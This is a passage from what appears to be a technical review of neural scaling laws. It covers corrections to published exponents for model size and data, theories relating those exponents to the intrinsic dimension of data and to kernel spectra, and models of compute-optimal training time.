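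Pearce and Song checked this on five very small models, of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. Counting all parameters gave a = 0.49, and leaving out the embedding tables gave 0.74. Their account explains only Kaplan's corrected value, 0.73. The additional faults Porian identified are needed to explain the raw value, 0.88.

A third team, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), found the same split in even simpler networks. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, they trained two-layer transformers that saw at most 100 tokens at a time. When they counted all parameters, the ratio of the model-size exponent to the data exponent was 0.94, so a ≈ 0.48. When they left the token tables out of the count, the exponents were 0.742 for model size and 0.386 for data. These add up to 1.13, but C = 6ND requires 1, so they are only a rough estimate. Still, the team got both results without changing the learning-rate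 schedule.

### How much of the error images and video share

Porian and colleagues note that Henighan's team also left out the output layer and used the long warm-up. They think 0.73 is the fair text value to compare, because Henighan's team tuned its smaller models. When they added both faults to their own tuned setup, they got 0.72 for text.

However, the same faults won't necessarily produce the same error in other modalities, because the size of the output layer depends on the number of possible tokens. A text transformer 512 numbers wide and eight layers deep has about 25 million parameters in its layers and another 26 million in an output layer for 50,257 tokens. Henighan's pixel models chose among 256 color values, so at the same width their output layer had 131,000 weights, compared with 50 million parameters in the layers. The mathematics models read single characters and had a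 similarly small vocabulary. Video and the coarser compressed images used 4,096 codes, so their output layers were between these sizes.

The warm-up should also matter less for pixels, because images need many more tokens per parameter and their best runs were therefore much longer than the warm-up. With a hundredth of a petaflop-day of compute, Kaplan's corrected formula gives a best text run of about 3 billion tokens, only twice the length of the warm-up. For the same compute, Henighan's formula for 32-by-32 images gives about 14 billion tokens, about 12 times the warm-up of 1.2 billion.

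The two faults that explain most of the revision for text can therefore explain little of the 0.64 to 0.75 that Henighan's team found for pixels. Either something else raised those values or they were roughly right. One possible cause is the fixed batch of 128 images. Another is reading small-budget losses from the middle of long runs, which Yan and colleagues avoided when they got a lower exponent, though this made little difference for text in Porian's experiments. The deflationary argument is right that the agreement at 0.7 was partly accidental, but the drop of 0.2 for text does not justify subtracting 0.2 from every modality.

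### Missing floors and rigid formulas

The loss floor has distorted comparisons too, though it affects the loss exponents more than a. When a power law sits on a constant E, the slope on a logarithmic graph is

apparent exponent = α × (reducible loss / total loss)

Besiroglu's fit for text has α = 0.348 and a loss floor of E = 1.82. With unlimited data, it gives a model of 100 million parameters a size term of 0.80 in a total loss of 2.61, so the apparent exponent is 0.11. At a billion parameters, the apparent exponent is 0.06. Henighan's team reported 0.070 for text, which is between these two values. Barkeshli and colleagues saw the same effect in six models from Pythia, a family of open language models. Leaving out the floor nearly halved the fitted exponent and made the mean squared error almost ten times larger.

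Leaving out the floor also accounts for much of why the loss for text seemed to fall slowly with compute. Kaplan's team found that it falls as C^(−0.057), while the Chinchilla fits give a γ of 0.155 to 0.178. When Pearce and Song left the floor and the token tables out of the Chinchilla law and restricted it to small models, they got 0.066 to 0.069. With the floor included, γ for text is within the range that Henighan's team measured for images, 0.10 to 0.19. The corrections therefore reduced both the agreement between modalities in a and the disagreement in γ.

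The floor affects the estimate of a only when researchers fit the additive law, and the quality of that fit is a separate concern. Hoffmann's team estimated a in three ways, and their fit of the additive law gave a confidence interval of 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval this narrow would require about 600,000 training runs, but the team had a little over 400. The fitting program's early stop also made the interval too narrow, because it left the estimates close to their starting points. The published fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while the other two methods gave 20. The refit agrees with those two methods, and its standard error for a is 0.02.

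Schaeffer's team found another flaw in the same data. The sizes that Hoffmann's team listed for its 50 models differ by up to 15.2% from those that a standard formula gives for their layers and widths. Unlike the missing output layer, this error hardly changes the fit, because the mismatch is similar across the range of sizes.

The additive law itself does less well. Barkeshli and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla runs with a small neural network and with kernel regression, a flexible method that predicts each run's loss from nearby runs. Both had nearly half the error of the additive law on held-out runs. When the team fitted the data exponent separately for each model size, it ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6, whereas the additive law assumes a single value. Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, compared formulas on 32 language and image-classification tasks,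 and the additive law was never the best at predicting larger runs. Videau and colleagues found that growing size and data together lowers the loss by more than the sum of the separate gains, an interaction the additive law leaves out.

None of this changes the exponent a much for text. The neural-network fit to the Chinchilla runs gives 0.48, and the additive law gives 0.51. But Barkeshli and colleagues warn that nearly all their fitted exponents depend on which range of budgets they include, and that ordinary confidence intervals don't account for this. The uncertainty must be larger for a modality with fewer runs and a narrower range.

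### A warning in the 2020 data

The conflict that Henighan's team found between its compute and data trends was an early sign that its exponents might be wrong. Under the additive law the two trends should run parallel, because at the best model size the data term falls with compute at the same rate, γ, as the whole reducible loss, and this rate equals β(1−a). The trends cross only if the measured γ is larger than β(1−a), which means that a is too high, γ is too high or β is too low.

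For text, the error was mainly in the exponent a. In Porian's experiments, the long warm-up and large batches raised the loss of small runs, while omitting the output layer from the compute count understated their compute. These errors nearly cancelled in the curve of loss against compute, which barely changed once they were corrected, but the same corrections lowered a from 0.84 to 0.50 on RefinedWeb. It is unknown whether the same holds for the images in which Henighan's team studied the crossing.

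The team guessed that small models use their data inefficiently and that the inefficiency fades with scale. In their plots, the learning curves of larger models came steadily closer to the limit set by the data. They expected the compute trend to bend eventually to follow that limit, and thought the best balance between model size and data might then change. This forecast was fairly accurate for text two years later, although the change came as much from better procedures at the same scale as from larger models.

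### What the corrections leave unexplained

A bias in the 2020 procedure can explain why several kinds of data shared a wrong exponent. It does not explain why later sweeps, by different teams with different code, still gave exponents mostly near one half for text, images and mixtures of the two. If the modalities had shared only the procedure, removing its faults should have let their exponents diverge.

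The reply is a good one, but nearly all the later teams train transformers with similar optimizers. The similarity might then be real but come more from transformers than from the data. Some evidence supports this. Porian and colleagues cite work by Bachmann and colleagues, who found a = 0.35 for image networks built only from fully connected layers. Barkeshli's team found about 0.42 for text when it switched to the maximal update parameterization, a rule for setting initial weights and learning rates so that training changes the features of wide and narrow networks by similar amounts. The team calls this result preliminary, and the runs also used half its standard context length and smaller batches, so the rule may not account for the whole difference. Still, a shift of 0.08 to 0.15 within one modality is as large as the gaps that single studies report between modalities.

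Separating these possibilities requires an experiment that varies the data and the method independently. One could train transformers, fully connected networks and recurrent networks on text, images and audio, using both next-token prediction and diffusion in each case. Each model would need settings tuned to its size, a count of all its parameters and a separate training run for each compute budget. If the agreement was mostly measurement error, careful measurement would give different exponents for different data on the same network. If the transformer sets the ratio α/β, the exponent would change with the network but not with the data. An exponent that stayed the same across both networks and data would need a more general explanation, such as the universality that Liu and Gore propose.

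Such a grid would be feasible at small scale. One of Porian's sweeps with a constant learning rate took 1.5×10^20 operations, and the search for good settings took another 2×10^20. Doing both for eighteen combinations would take about 6×10^21 operations, around 1% of the compute that trained Chinchilla. With a standard error of 0.02 in each cell, which Besiroglu's team reached with 240 runs, the grid could detect differences of about 0.06. Extending it to larger models would take much more compute. Videau's team reduces the compute needed by training small models on a lot of data and larger ones on little, skipping the most compute-intensive combinations. On a published set of text runs, this used a tenth of the full grid's compute, and their law still predicted the largest held-out losses to within about 1.5%. A law that predicts loss this well can still give the wrong best size, so the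 grid would also need direct sweeps at a few compute budgets.

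## The dimension of the data

The number of ways in which the data can vary is an obvious candidate for a property that changes α and β together and so cancels in their ratio. For example, a camera might photograph a statue repeatedly from the same spot while a lamp moves up and down and from side to side between shots. Each photograph may have a million pixels, but the two numbers that give the lamp's position determine every pixel. The photographs therefore form a curved two-dimensional sheet in the space of all possible million-pixel pictures. A sheet like this, of any dimension, is called a manifold, and its intrinsic dimension d is the number of independent directions along it.

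The intrinsic dimension of the data, d, has little to do with the number of pixels or tokens. A photograph in ImageNet, a standard collection, consists of 150,528 numbers at the usual resolution, but Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) estimated in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* that d is between 26 and 43. They also tested whether d or the number of pixels affects how many examples a classifier needs. Using an image generator with 128 adjustable inputs, they made pictures of two breeds of dog and resized them to between 16 and 256 pixels a side. The classifier needed about the same number of examples at every size. When they fixed the size and let more of the generator's inputs vary, from 16 up to 128, it needed more examples.

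The dimension d depends on the task but not on N, which the network's designer chooses. A network that only has to report the lamp's height can ignore its sideways position, and a network that predicts the next token needs only the features of the text that are relevant to that token.

### From cells to an exponent

In *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (2020), the physicists Sharma and Kaplan worked out what d implies for α. Suppose that the network must learn a smooth function on a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. Cut the cube into N equal cells with sides of length s. The cells fill the cube, so N·s^d = 1 and

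s = N^(−1/d)

Now approximate the function separately in each cell. A single constant per cell misses the true value by an amount proportional to s, because that is how far a smooth function can drift across the cell. A linear piece does better. It matches the slope as well as the value, so only the curvature is left, and the miss is proportional to s². The loss is the square of the miss, so

L ∝ s⁴ = N^(−4/d), which means α = 4/d

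Two steps connect this to real networks. First, networks built from the common ReLU unit, which outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through unchanged, compute functions made of linear pieces. A network can have far more pieces than parameters, but it cannot adjust all the pieces independently, so Sharma and Kaplan measure capacity by N. Second, language models minimise cross-entropy instead of squared error, but near the optimum the reducible loss is approximately a sum of squared errors in the predicted probabilities, so it too falls as s⁴.

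Halving the side of the cells cuts the reducible loss by a factor of 16 and takes 2^d times as many parameters, which is 16 times for d = 4 and about a trillion times for d = 40. Increasing the parameters tenfold removes 90% of the reducible loss at d = 4 and 21% at d = 40. A high dimension also extends the power law over a wider range of model sizes, because each halving takes so many more parameters. Sharma and Kaplan offer this as the reason smooth scaling can last over many orders of magnitude.

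The 4 in α = 4/d is less certain than the d, because it assumes a smooth function and many natural signals are rough. In turbulent flow, for example, the velocity changes over a distance l only as l^h, with h about 1/3. *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* (Succi, Coveney and Hansen, 2026) suggests α = 4h/d for such data. The argument above gives 2h/d instead, since linear pieces approximate such a rough function no better than constants do. *Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks* (Havrilla and Liao, 2024) proves that transformers can reach this 2h/d rate for h up to 1. *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) likewise converts published exponents into dimensions with d = 2/α, and offers the results only as orders of magnitude. Any dimension inferred from a loss curve is therefore uncertain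 by a factor of two, even before measurement error.

### Measuring d from neighbours

The formula can predict α only if d is measured independently. Researchers usually estimate d from the distances between neighbouring data points. In d dimensions, the number of points within a distance r of a given point grows as r^d, so the ratio r₂/r₁ of the distances to its second-nearest and nearest points exceeds a value μ with probability μ^(−d). They compute this ratio for thousands of points and read d off the slope of a logarithmic plot. A related method uses the distances to more neighbours.

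The median ratio is 1.41 for d = 2, 1.035 for d = 20 and 1.007 for d = 100. In high dimensions all the neighbours are almost equally far away, so the method has to work with tiny differences. Sharma and Kaplan found that its estimates on artificial data were fairly accurate up to about 20 dimensions and usually too low beyond that. Pope and colleagues checked a similar method on generated pictures with ten free inputs and estimated a dimension of about ten. On real collections, however, their estimate depended on how many neighbours they used. For ImageNet it was 26 with three neighbours and 43 with ten.

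Pope and colleagues measured distances between pictures directly. Distances between pieces of text can't be measured this way, so researchers measure distances between a trained network's activations, the lists of numbers it computes internally for each token. Sharma and Kaplan used activations from the last layer before the output. In their experiments, d rose by only about 10% from the smallest networks to the largest, so it was roughly independent of network size, as a property of the data should be.

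### Two predictions for the best model size

To get from α to the allocation exponent a, the theory needs β as well. Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, applied the same geometry to the training data. If D examples are scattered over the manifold, the distance from a new point to the nearest example shrinks as D^(−1/d), just as the side of a cell shrinks as N^(−1/d). A network that interpolates smoothly between its examples then has β = 4/d. With α = β,

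a = 1/2 and γ = 2/d

for every d. This is the result that an explanation of the regularity needs, because γ varies with d while a does not. The imaginary domains X and Y, with both exponents at 0.05 or at 0.5, would have dimensions of 80 and 8.

Bahri and colleagues proved only that the loss falls at least as fast as D^(−1/d) or N^(−1/d). The 4 in the exponent comes from further assumptions about smoothness. They also derived each exponent in the limit where the other resource is unlimited, a regime they call resolution-limited, whereas a compute-optimal model is trained with limited amounts of both. In their other regime, called variance-limited, there is so much data or so wide a network that only random fluctuations around a limiting model remain. The remaining loss then falls as 1/D, or as one over the width of the network. They found an exponent of 1 in that regime for every dataset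 and network they tried, whatever the dimension.

Noise brings the two regimes together. Suppose that the examples contain random errors. A network with N parameters will fit some of them, and in the standard statistical analysis this adds a loss proportional to N/D, so that

L = A·N^(−4/d) + B·N/D

apart from the floor. If one picks the best N for each D, the loss falls as D^(−4/(4+d)), which is the classical rate for noisy data. With a fixed compute budget, D = C/(6N) turns the second term into 6B·N²/C, and minimising the sum gives

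a = d/(2d + 4)

The formula a = β/(α+β) gives the same answer with α = 4/d and β = 4/(4+d). For d = 50 the exponent is 0.48, too close to one half for current sweeps to distinguish. For d = 4 it is 0.33. The exponent cannot exceed one half, and it should be clearly lower for modalities of low dimension.

Language models seem to belong with the noisy case, because a text shows which word came next but not the probabilities of the possible next words, so every training token is a random draw. Since α = 4/d, the noisy formula can also be written a = 1/(2 + α), which can be checked without measuring d.

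| Data | Fit | α | a with noise, 1/(2+α) | a from the fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Aghajanyan and colleagues | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Molecules | Aghajanyan and colleagues | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Speech with transcripts | Aghajanyan and colleagues | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Speech | Aghajanyan and colleagues | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Text | Aghajanyan and colleagues | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Images | Aghajanyan and colleagues | 0.13 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
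| Images with captions | Aghajanyan and colleagues | 0.12 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Speech with text | Manakul and colleagues | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Text | Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.51 |

For the seven kinds of data that Aghajanyan and colleagues fitted, the noisy formula's prediction of a is off by about 0.03 on average, compared with about 0.05 for a constant one half. This is weaker support for the formula than it appears, because their a is calculated from α and β, so an error that makes α too large lowers both the fitted and the predicted a. The speech result from Manakul and colleagues is better evidence, because their direct sweep also gave 0.37. Text, which researchers have measured most carefully, fits worst. Its a of 0.51 is four standard errors above the prediction, although a different way of counting parameters could change it by more than that gap.

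The classical rate also requires β to be smaller than α. Havrilla and Liao tested the relation, β = α/(1+α), on the original Chinchilla exponents. From α = 0.34 they predicted β = 0.25, and the published value was 0.28. But the corrected fit by Besiroglu and colleagues has β = 0.366, slightly above α. Sharma and Kaplan had noted in 2020 that measured exponents for data were almost always a little larger than those for model size. On this point the results for text fit the noise-free version better, though the theory does not explain why.

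### Tests with a known dimension

The theory's predictions are most accurate when the experimenter sets d. Sharma and Kaplan built a "teacher", a network with random weights whose output depended on 2 to 19 input numbers, and trained "student" networks of many sizes to imitate it on an unlimited supply of examples. The students' loss followed a power law with 4/α close to the d measured in their activations. When Sharma and Kaplan replaced the squared error with the p-th power of the error, on a problem with d of about 7, the exponent changed to 2p/d, matching the cell argument. Bahri and colleagues repeated the experiment with a limited number of examples and 2 to 9 input numbers, and found β close to 4/d.

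These results establish α ≈ β ≈ 4/d for one type of problem. But the students learned from the teacher's exact outputs, including its exact probabilities, so the experiments had none of the randomness of next-token prediction. Neither team ran an isoFLOP sweep, which would have tested a directly. Such a sweep would take little compute. If the teacher had four inputs and the students learned from answers sampled at random from its probabilities, the noisy formula would predict a = 0.33 and the noise-free formula 0.5, a difference that existing methods can detect.

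Physics provides a case between artificial and natural data. *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates* (2026) studies networks that replace slow calculations of particle interactions. The number of independent variables in each interaction is known beforehand, so nobody has to estimate d. The paper uses the manifold formula only as a lower bound on the exponent, and the bound held.

Results on photographs are mixed. Sharma and Kaplan trained small image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32 photographs in ten classes, and found that 4/α matched d quite well. Bahri and colleagues, who varied the amount of data for two kinds of image network on several standard datasets, called the relationship "less clear". Two of their other experiments do support a link between the data's dimension and the exponent. Merging the 100 classes of a similar dataset into broader ones made the task easier but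 left β unchanged, while adding random noise to the pictures, which spreads them into more dimensions, changed β markedly. The exponent thus seems to depend on the pictures and not on the task, which is in slight tension with Sharma and Kaplan's view that the manifold depends on the task as well.

The theory also implies that the type of network can affect the exponents only through d. The value a = 0.35 that Bachmann and colleagues found for fully connected image networks is hard to reconcile with this. The noise-free formula cannot produce it, and the noisy one produces it only if d is about 5, which is lower than any published estimate for photographs.

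### The same pictures at three resolutions

Henighan and colleagues trained image models on the same photographs at three resolutions, which provides a harder test. The formula d = 4/α converts the models' exponents into dimensions.

| Data | α | Implied d |
|---|---|---|
| Images, 8×8 pixels | 0.24 | 17 |
| Images, 16×16 pixels | 0.22 | 18 |
| Images, 32×32 pixels | 0.13 | 31 |
| Images, 256 codes | 0.13 | 31 |
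| Video, 256 codes a frame | 0.24 | 17 |

The figures for photographs are plausible. Pope and colleagues shrank ImageNet pictures to 32 by 32 pixels and, using two classes at a time, estimated d at between 15 and 22, while all of CIFAR-10 gave 13 to 26. The web photographs in Henighan's set are much more varied than two classes, so 31 is believable. A rise with resolution also makes sense, because shrinking a detailed photograph to 8 by 8 pixels destroys most of the ways in which it could differ from others. It is less clear why the implied dimension hardly changes between the first two sizes and then jumps by 13.

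Henighan and colleagues also measured the loss on a thousand individual test pictures and found much the same trend with model size from the easiest to the hardest. If some pictures came from a part of the manifold with far more dimensions, the loss on those pictures should have fallen more slowly as models grew.

The formula gives video about half the dimension of a single image, although a clip should have at least as high a dimension because it contains everything in its first frame plus whatever moves. The clips used the same encoding as the compressed images, with 256 codes a frame. A defender of the formula could answer that most of a clip is easy to predict once the first frame is known, and that only the features needed to predict the next token count. That may be right, but then nobody could have predicted the exponent by measuring the dimension of the clips. The measured exponent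 could also be wrong, because the video set was small, its loss floor was uncertain and the largest models were not fully trained.

For the best model size, the noise-free theory gives an exponent a of 0.5 at all three resolutions, and the noisy version gives 0.45, 0.45 and 0.47. The values that Henighan and colleagues measured are all above 0.6, which neither version allows, though their procedure may have inflated them. In later sweeps, Yan and colleagues found that a rises with resolution, as the noisy formula predicts. But the predicted rise of about 0.02 is too small for any such sweep to detect, so the trend they saw must have another cause.

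### What text does to the formula

The original paper's prediction failed most for text. Using the exponent of 0.076 from Kaplan and colleagues, Sharma and Kaplan got 4/α ≈ 53. They then measured d in the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model with 117 million parameters. They found a d of at least 90 when they took one token from each of 10,000 texts, but about 7 when they took all 1,024 tokens from one continuous passage. They concluded that the manifold of text may look different at different scales, so that no single dimension describes it.

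Subtracting the loss floor raises α from 0.076 to about 0.35 and lowers 4/α to between 11 and 12, which is further from the measured dimension of 90. Succi and colleagues object that the total loss is what matters in practice, and that its slope remains small whatever one subtracts. They accept the formula α = 4/d, put d at around 100 for language models, and conclude that any data with d above 40 will have an exponent below 0.1, which they consider unsustainable. But the cell argument concerns the error that a bigger network can remove, so 4/d should be compared with the exponent of the reducible loss.

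Havrilla and Liao found much lower dimensions for text, between 13 and 20. They used a different method and sampled 32 tokens from each document instead of one, which may matter because the single-passage result differed so much from the rest. For a dimension of 16, the formula predicts an α of 4/16 = 0.25, fairly close to the 0.35 measured with the floor subtracted.

Havrilla and Liao's own test used neither choice. They trained models with 125 million parameters on three collections (web text, database code and simple children's stories) and compared the fall in loss with their formula for noisy or rough data, β = 2/(2+d). The predictions were within 0.02 of the measured exponents, and the stories, which had the lowest dimension, had the highest exponent, as the formula predicts. However, all the measured exponents lay between 0.10 and 0.15, so a constant guess of 0.125 would have been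 almost as accurate. They also fitted straight lines to the total loss, so their exponents include the flattening caused by the loss floor. Their prediction for model size was less accurate. For web text, 2/d is about 0.13, while Kaplan and colleagues measured 0.076.

The theory can therefore succeed or fail on text depending on how one samples tokens, whether one subtracts the floor and whether one puts 2 or 4 in the numerator. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) write in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* that no earlier theory could quantitatively predict the exponents of a modern language model. They derive the data exponent from correlations between words, without a manifold.

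### Whether text has a manifold at all

Text consists of tokens from a finite list, and a finite set of points has dimension zero. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) points out that this remains true inside a language model, because its layers can only move the points around. Strictly speaking, d is therefore zero for text, but this does not rule out the cell argument, which needs only that the number of cells required to cover the data grows as s^(−d) over the range of s that real networks reach. A finite set can meet this condition while the cells are too large to separate its points.

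A more serious objection is that the points may not resemble a manifold even at a coarse scale. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, examined the tables that convert tokens into vectors in four open language models. Around each token, they counted how many others lay within a growing radius. On a smooth manifold, the count grows as a steady power of the radius, and a sudden change in that power means a sharp corner, a pinch or very strong curvature. They found significant changes at 33 to 68 tokens in each model, out of 32,000 to 50,000. The estimated dimension also varied widely between tokens. In GPT-2, it was below 20 for a quarter of the tokens and above 531 for another quarter.

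The irregular tokens are about one in a thousand, so alone they would hardly affect an average loss. The varying dimension matters more, because a theory with one d per modality then has no single value to use. One reply, *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026), gives up the single smooth surface and assumes only that each small neighbourhood of related meanings lies near its own manifold. Another, *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026), argues that the later layers, which combine each token with its context, arrange their activations near a low-dimensional manifold even if the input table does not. Sharma and Kaplan also measured d in a late layer, so this is the right place to look. Robinson and colleagues dispute that context can help. They prove that longer sequences do not permanently remove the singular points, and that under certain conditions the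 singularities reach the model's output.

The evidence for a manifold in the later layers consists of dimension estimates, which Schulte and Rügamer show are unreliable. Almost every layer of a network can stretch distances only by a limited factor, and a map of that kind cannot increase the dimension of a set. Yet the standard estimates rise through the early layers of both image and language models, so they cannot be measuring the true dimension, even with a constant bias. *Symmetry without a manifold* (2026) gives another example from clock arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round after reaching a maximum. The exact solution is a set of symmetric positions with no intrinsic dimension, but the estimators still return a plausible number.

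This criticism undermines the measured dimensions of text and most comparisons between 4/α and activations in real networks, but not the teacher-student results, where the experimenter knew the number of inputs.

### A bound instead of an equation

Sharma and Kaplan stated their result as an inequality, α ≥ 4/d, with equality only for functions that have no special structure. One example of structure they gave is a function that is the sum of two parts, one depending on three inputs and the other on six different inputs. The data have nine dimensions, but a network can learn the parts separately, so the harder part limits how fast the loss falls. When they trained students on such a teacher, 4/α was close to the measured dimension of the harder part alone, 5.3, although the measured d of the whole was roughly 8, about the sum of the two parts.

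Text may well consist of many separable parts, which would explain why the measured d exceeds 4/α. But if d can exceed 4/α by any amount, only an exponent below 4/d can refute the theory, and measuring d for a new modality gives at most the slowest rate at which models could improve on it.

The inequality also weakens the result for a, because lower bounds of 4/d on both α and β don't determine their ratio. Recovering a = 1/2 requires assuming that separable structure helps data and parameters equally. This is plausible for the sum of two parts, since a network that has split the problem needs only enough examples to cover each part. But the tests of the sum varied only network size, so β for such problems is unknown.

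The manifold theory can be tested more sharply against Liu and Gore's view that α is 1/3 for every kind of data. If they are right, the formula would require d = 12 for every modality. Finding the same α in data of clearly different dimension would count against the manifold theory. Researchers can already run this experiment with generated pictures, where the number of free inputs limits d.

Estimates of d follow similar patterns in independently trained networks, so they must measure something, even if that is not dimension. Schulte and Rügamer found that they closely track how evenly the variance of the activations spreads over different directions. Bahri and colleagues had already linked this spread to dimension in linear models, showing that a smooth manifold of dimension d limits how slowly the variances can fall off, and that this fall-off sets both α and β.

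## Power-law spectra of features

Statisticians call the list of variances along independent directions, in order of size, a spectrum. Suppose that two features describe each photograph, the brightness of its left half and that of its right half, and that each has a variance of 1. Bright photographs tend to be bright on both sides, so let the correlation be 0.8. The covariance matrix, which holds the variances on its diagonal and the shared variation elsewhere, is then

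( 1  0.8 )
( 0.8  1 )

and its eigenvalues are 1.8 and 0.2. The larger is the variance along the direction in which both halves brighten together, and the smaller is the variance along the direction in which one brightens as the other darkens. One direction therefore holds 90% of the variance.

A kernel gives the similarity of any two examples, here the sum of the products of their features, and it has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the covariance matrix. Kernels matter for neural networks because a very wide network, with its weights suitably scaled, changes so little in training that it behaves like a linear model with fixed features (reviewed in *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression*, Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan, 2024). Each parameter supplies one feature, the rate at which the output changes with that parameter. Researchers call the kernel of these features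 the neural tangent kernel and training in this regime lazy.

### The variance that a model misses

Bahri and colleagues assumed that the eigenvalues fall as i^−(1+σ) and that the quantity to predict, the target, depends equally on all the underlying features. Their model has N features, each a random mixture of the underlying ones, so it can represent at most N independent directions. The directions with the most variance dominate every mixture. The model therefore captures roughly the N largest eigenvalues, and its loss is the sum of the others:

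L(N) ≈ Σ_{i>N} i^−(1+σ) ≈ N^−σ/σ

For σ = 1, the eigenvalues are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. The first ten features leave 5.8% of the variance unexplained, and the first hundred leave 0.6%.

A shortage of examples has the same effect. D examples can fix at most D independent directions, and they mostly reveal the ones along which the data vary most, so the loss falls as D^−σ. Bahri and colleagues derived this for any σ with methods from statistical physics. They also showed that swapping random features for random training points turns one problem into the other. The result is

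α = β = σ, so a = 1/2 and γ = σ/2

whatever the spectrum. In tests on random-feature models of handwritten digits, the exponents for size and data both followed the σ of the kernel.

The manifold argument is a special case of the spectral theory, through a theorem that goes back to Hermann Weyl. If a kernel on a d-dimensional manifold has t derivatives, its eigenvalues fall at least as fast as n^−(1+t/d). On a circle, or its d-dimensional version, the torus, the eigenvectors are waves. The number of waves with frequency up to f grows as f^d, and t derivatives require their strengths to fall at least as fast as f^−(d+t). Ranking the waves by frequency, so that n grows as f^d, gives the theorem's exponent. Hence σ is at least t/d, and when t = 4 and the bound is exact, σ equals the 4/d of the manifold formula. The spectral theory is broader because data can have a measurable spectrum without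 lying on any manifold, as critics of the manifold theory argue is the case for text.

Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022) solved a similar model for finite N and D in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*. They generated data from hidden variables with power-law variances (the latent space), passed it through random features and calculated the fit exactly. With some regularization, such as a penalty on large weights, the best N grew in direct proportion to D, because each new example reveals one more latent feature and the model needs one more parameter to store it. Data with a flat spectrum gave no scaling law, and the power law broke down once N or D exceeded the number of latent dimensions. If the model applied to text, the latent space would need far more than 1.4 trillion dimensions, the number of tokens that Chinchilla trained on. The data could still have a small intrinsic dimension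 d, since functions on even a circle (d = 1) can contain waves of infinitely many frequencies.

Two well-known power laws resemble this spectrum but differ from it. The first describes the waves that make up photographs, whose power falls roughly as the inverse square of their frequency. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) cites David Field's 1987 measurements of this as evidence for power-law eigenvalues. But Field's measurements concern raw pixels, not a network's features, and the number of waves up to frequency f grows as f², so the i-th largest variance falls only as 1/i. The second is Zipf's law, under which the frequency of the r-th most common word is about proportional to 1/r. *Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse* (2025) also cites word frequencies as evidence for power-law eigenvalues, but word frequencies are eigenvalues only for a model with one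 on-off feature per word.

Taken literally, both laws have σ = 0, where the sum of the remaining eigenvalues no longer falls as a power of N. *Scaling Laws in Linear Regression* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a similar case, in which the eigenvalues fall as 1/i times a negative power of log i. The loss then falls only as a power of log N and log D.

### Training time as a separate resource

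The kernel result a = 1/2 assumes that models train until the loss stops falling, which usually takes many passes over the data, but the formula C = 6ND counts the compute for only one pass. A theory of compute-optimal size therefore has to account for how much a model learns in a limited number of steps.

Gradient descent reduces the error along direction i at a rate proportional to its eigenvalue, so after t steps about e^(−λ_i·t) of the error remains, in suitable units of time. The model has learned a direction once t exceeds 1/λ_i = i^(1+σ), and after t steps it has learned about t^(1/(1+σ)) directions. N parameters, by contrast, can represent N directions. With σ = 0.5, ten times the parameters make room for ten times as many directions, but ten times the steps teach the model only 4.6 times as many. An efficient budget matches the two numbers, so t = N^(1+σ), the compute grows as N·t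 = N^(2+σ), and

a = 1/(2+σ)

Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024) derived this rule in *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws*. They assumed fixed features in random mixtures, gradient descent on a squared error and enough data that only size and time limit the loss. They also let the target favor some directions over others. Write its squared weight on direction i as i^−κ, so that κ = 0 is the even case and a larger κ makes an easier task. Then

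α = σ + κ and β = (σ + κ)/(1 + σ)

where β now describes training steps, each on fresh data. The κ cancels in the ratio, except for very easy targets, but the σ does not. So a is always below one half, and steps should grow faster than parameters. For σ = 0.5 the model should grow as C^0.40 and the steps as C^0.60.

Lin and colleagues proved the same rule for linear regression in which the model sees each example once. They assumed Gaussian data, noisy labels, an evenly weighted target and a step size that shrinks during training. Their bounds hold for any N and D, up to constant factors. In simulations with σ = 0.5, they fitted α = 0.54 and β = 0.34, where the theory predicts 0.50 and 0.33. With σ = 1, they fitted α = 1.07 and β = 0.49, where it predicts 1.0 and 0.5.

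They mainly wanted to explain why the empirical law has no term for fitted noise, such as the N/D of the manifold theory. They showed that a single pass barely learns the weak directions, including the noise in them, so the error from fitted noise never outgrows the other two errors. Their a = 1/(2+σ) matches the noisy manifold formula, a = 1/(2+α), because α = σ for an even target. For somewhat easier targets, with κ between 0 and 1, they had to reduce the step size to control the noise. Then a becomes 1/(2+σ+κ), which again equals 1/(2+α). The 2025 paper on data reuse extends their analysis to several passes, where steps and examples are separate resources, and finds that reuse helps when data are scarce.

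### Seven regions and their best sizes

Paquette, Xiao and colleagues (2024) found in *4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws* that the terms for size and time are not always the ones that matter. Their model also has fixed random features, Gaussian data and a squared error, but its labels are free of noise and its optimizer, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), uses small batches and a constant step size. Two further terms appear. One comes from the random mixing of features, which scatters small parts of the strong directions among the weak ones, where they are learned slowly. The other comes from the randomness of small batches. The combinations of spectrum and target fall into four phases, the first split into three regions and the last into two. The table gives five of the seven regions in the notation used here.

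| Region | Spectrum | Target | a | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ia | σ > 0 | κ < 1 | 1/(2+σ) | (σ+κ)/(2+σ) |
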